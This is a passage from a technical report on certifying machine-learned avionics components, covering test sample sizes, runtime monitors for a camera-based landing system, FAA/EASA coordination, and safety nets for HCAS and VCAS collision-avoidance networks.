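- If the team only added training data from other airports, and nobody used the test results to make decisions, it can replay the old recordings. At 520 images per approach and 5 milliseconds per image, 3,000 approaches take about two hours. The new airports still need tests of their own.

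Replay suits guidance that a pilot follows by hand, but it is weaker evidence for an automatic landing because a different output would have changed the flight path and every later image.

Retraining until a version passes increases the chance of accepting one that fails too often. A version that fails on 1 in 1,000 approaches has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-approach test. With five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% takes about 4,600 approaches per version, or 23,000 in all.

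A component also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. For a 90% chance of getting through 3,000 approaches without a failure, its true failure rate must be no higher than about 1 in 28,000. Adversarial testing can save the most work here, because the team can find and fix failures that would otherwise make the component fail the expensive final test.

### Why attack results do not count towards the total

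Attack runs, like steered simulations, are not a random sample of normal operations, so the formula does not apply to them. Suppose the detector fails whenever the sun is low, which happens on 1 approach in 100, and an attack tool does 3,000 runs with haze without finding a failure. Entering 3,000 in the formula would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100.

Levy and Perl likewise point out that the reliability of statistical verification in general depends on how the tester samples the inputs. Their proposed certificate covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

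### The Collins cruise-level function

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, report that the company deliberately chose a low-risk trial, in which a compact level D network replaces a heavier algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes.

Collins began with a white paper for the FAA, which covered three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
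- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings;
- test results on accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

The resulting Issue Paper, number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the network's assurance requirements. EASA likewise expects the full rigour of whatever assurance level the learned component has. This matters for designs such as the runway sign reader, whose developers used two different networks to justify a lower level for each. The rule does not clearly exclude their argument, because it rests on redundancy, but an applicant should establish whether it is acceptable before relying on it.

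The old algorithm could presumably calculate the right answer for any input, so Collins could also produce labelled test cases by computer. For such a function, 300,000 tests require only processing time, whereas testing a runway detector requires flights and labels.

The case is a useful template for what to submit, but a poor basis for estimating the extra work. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no hours, test counts or accuracy figures. They describe an agreed method of compliance but do not report an approved product.

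EASA has applied its draft objectives to applications from several manufacturers through special conditions and Certification Review Items. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said a traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. An applicant should ask EASA where that project stands, because its conditions would be a better guide to the workload than any draft. The budget also has to cover the continuous assessment after certification.

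### Doing the work once for two authorities

One set of landing approaches can supply both EASA's evidence on stability and the FAA's on sensitivity, provided the team agrees on the operating conditions and pass rules with both authorities beforehand. If one authority wants 95% confidence and the other 99%, for example, the team should fly 4,600 approaches instead of 3,000 and use them for both. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, applicants may have to duplicate their certification work, at a cost that would probably rule out learned components, but this seems too pessimistic for the tests themselves.

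The duplication is more likely to come from negotiation and paperwork, since the FAA concentrates on the finished network and EASA also wants records of how the team trained it. A team that cites Issue 2 of EASA's guidance may also have to redo its cross-references, because Proposed Issue 3 renumbers the objectives, merges IMP-09 with IMP-10 and splits LM-04 in two.

Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US-EU safety agreement, which lets each authority accept the other's findings. Until then, they advise companies to build modular learned components that can meet the stricter of the two sets of requirements.

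The FAA and EASA have promised closer cooperation. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that regular leadership reviews will track certification pathways and flight deck automation. However, a promise to hold reviews does not justify reducing the hours planned for assurance work.

### Three ways to need less from the tools

A team can also change the design so that less depends on attacks, proofs and explanations.

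| Approach | Work it removes | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-criticality function | Evidence for the higher assurance levels | Showing that a wrong output really has little effect |
| Runtime monitor with a conventional backup | Some of the evidence that the network is right in every condition | Building and testing the monitor, the backup and the switch between them |
| Safety net | Statistical estimates of accuracy | A complete and correct table of answers, and evidence for situations between its entries |

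### Low-criticality functions

In Daedalean's landing aid, finding the runway is a level D function, a lower assurance level than guidance. A first product that only draws a box around a runway the pilot can see does not need to locate the corners to within two pixels.

EASA and the FAA both favour starting with lower-risk uses. EASA will initially accept only learned components below levels A and B, trained on labelled data before flight. The FAA suggests starting with level D advisory functions and gaining early experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

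The added work mostly concerns pilots. The team has to show that they keep looking outside and would notice a box around the wrong runway. If pilots come to depend on the box, the level D classification no longer holds. The product is also less useful, but recordings from service could later supply many of the approaches that the guidance function needs, if someone labels them.

### Runtime monitors with a conventional backup

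A monitor checks the network's output in flight and switches to a conventional system when the output looks wrong. In theory, this greatly reduces testing. Suppose undetected wrong guidance may occur on at most 1 approach in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 approaches. The team could instead show that the network is wrong on fewer than 1 approach in 100, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those errors. Showing the first takes about 300 approaches, and showing the second takes about 3,000 wrong outputs.

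Getting enough wrong outputs is difficult. A network that errs on 1 approach in 100 would need 300,000 approaches to produce 3,000 of them. The saving therefore depends on creating errors artificially and showing that the monitor would do equally well on real ones. The Stanford monitor built on a network's internal features would need the same evidence.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. It works in four steps:

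1. The network estimates the positions of the four runway corners and the uncertainty of each.
2. Conventional code finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners to the runway's known dimensions.
3. The code calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
4. If they are too far from the network's estimates, given the stated uncertainties, the monitor rejects the image.

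In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fitted all four corners, so the monitor could detect the mistake. The team then added an error of the same size to its validation images, and the monitor's scores clearly separated these cases from the normal ones.

This is good evidence for one kind of error. Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting the aircraft's position and attitude uses six, leaving two independent checks. The monitor cannot detect an error that looks like a different aircraft position. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the monitor will find a position that fits and accept them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. Adding other known points, such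 as painted markings, would provide more checks.

The monitor needs careful verification too. Its stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The text describes the monitor's decision correctly, but the printed algorithm rejects an image when a probability density is high. With four corners, this would discard the good images and keep the bad ones.

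False alarms are another drawback. If the monitor wrongly rejected 1 image in 1,000, and these errors were independent, about 41% of approaches with 520 images would have at least one false alarm. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

The backup may be hard to provide. Airbus had a radio landing system available in its A350 take-off trials, but a camera-based landing aid is most useful at small airfields that lack one. The backup there may be the pilot's own view or a go-around, and the team has to show that it works from every point on the approach. The monitor and any backup software also have to meet DO-178C, probably at the level of the function they protect, which is familiar work for avionics teams but still adds to the total.

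### Safety nets

A safety net suits a function for which a complete table of correct answers already exists. The network replaces most of the table, and a smaller table stores the cases it gets wrong:

1. The team runs the network on every entry in the original table.
2. Wherever the network is wrong, the team stores the correct answer in an exception table.
3. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest entry and looks in the exception table first. It uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

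*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) builds safety nets for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems based on early ACAS X prototypes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
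| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per entry | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The last row, which is simple arithmetic, undermines the case for using a network in these two examples. A plain table of the best advisory for each entry would give exactly the same answers in less memory, with no network to assure. Christensen and colleagues instead compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a much larger ACAS Xu table needs. They say a more compact format could shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, but a plain table with four bits per entry would take about 17 MiB.

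A network could be worthwhile for the full ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of its table has about 1.2 billion entries, too many to fit in a flight management computer with 512 MB of memory even at one byte per entry. But at HCAS's error rate, each part would still need about 4.2 million exceptions, and the researchers warn against treating their size figures as estimates for a certified system.

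The savings in assurance work are more convincing. Christensen and colleagues match the method to eleven of EASA's objectives. For LM-04, the team no longer has to estimate the gap between development and service, because the combined system is correct at every entry. The check is also quick to repeat, taking about half an hour on a workstation for all 36.5 million VCAS entries at the measured speeds. Rounding can change which entries the network gets wrong, so the team should repeat the check and rebuild the exceptions on the flight computer.

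The claims for stability and robustness are too strong. HCAS has entries every 9 degrees of bearing, so the software may place an aircraft 21,000 feet away about 1,600 feet to one side of its true position. A little sensor noise can also move a situation to the next entry and change the advice. Checking each entry separately does not show that neighbouring entries give consistent advice. The original systems reduced this problem by interpolating between entries.

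Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, whose developers used verifiers to prove the network's answers across whole regions between entries. This covers the gaps, but false proofs become a problem again because a region with a false proof would get no exception. The study covered 304,000 regions, all for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach.

A safety net also copies any mistake in the original table, and it does not change EASA's initial restriction to levels C and D. The runway detector cannot use one because nobody can list every possible image of a runway with its correct corner positions. The method suits functions that replace an existing calculation. The Collins cruise-level function might be suitable if its inputs fit on a grid small enough to check completely but too large to store.
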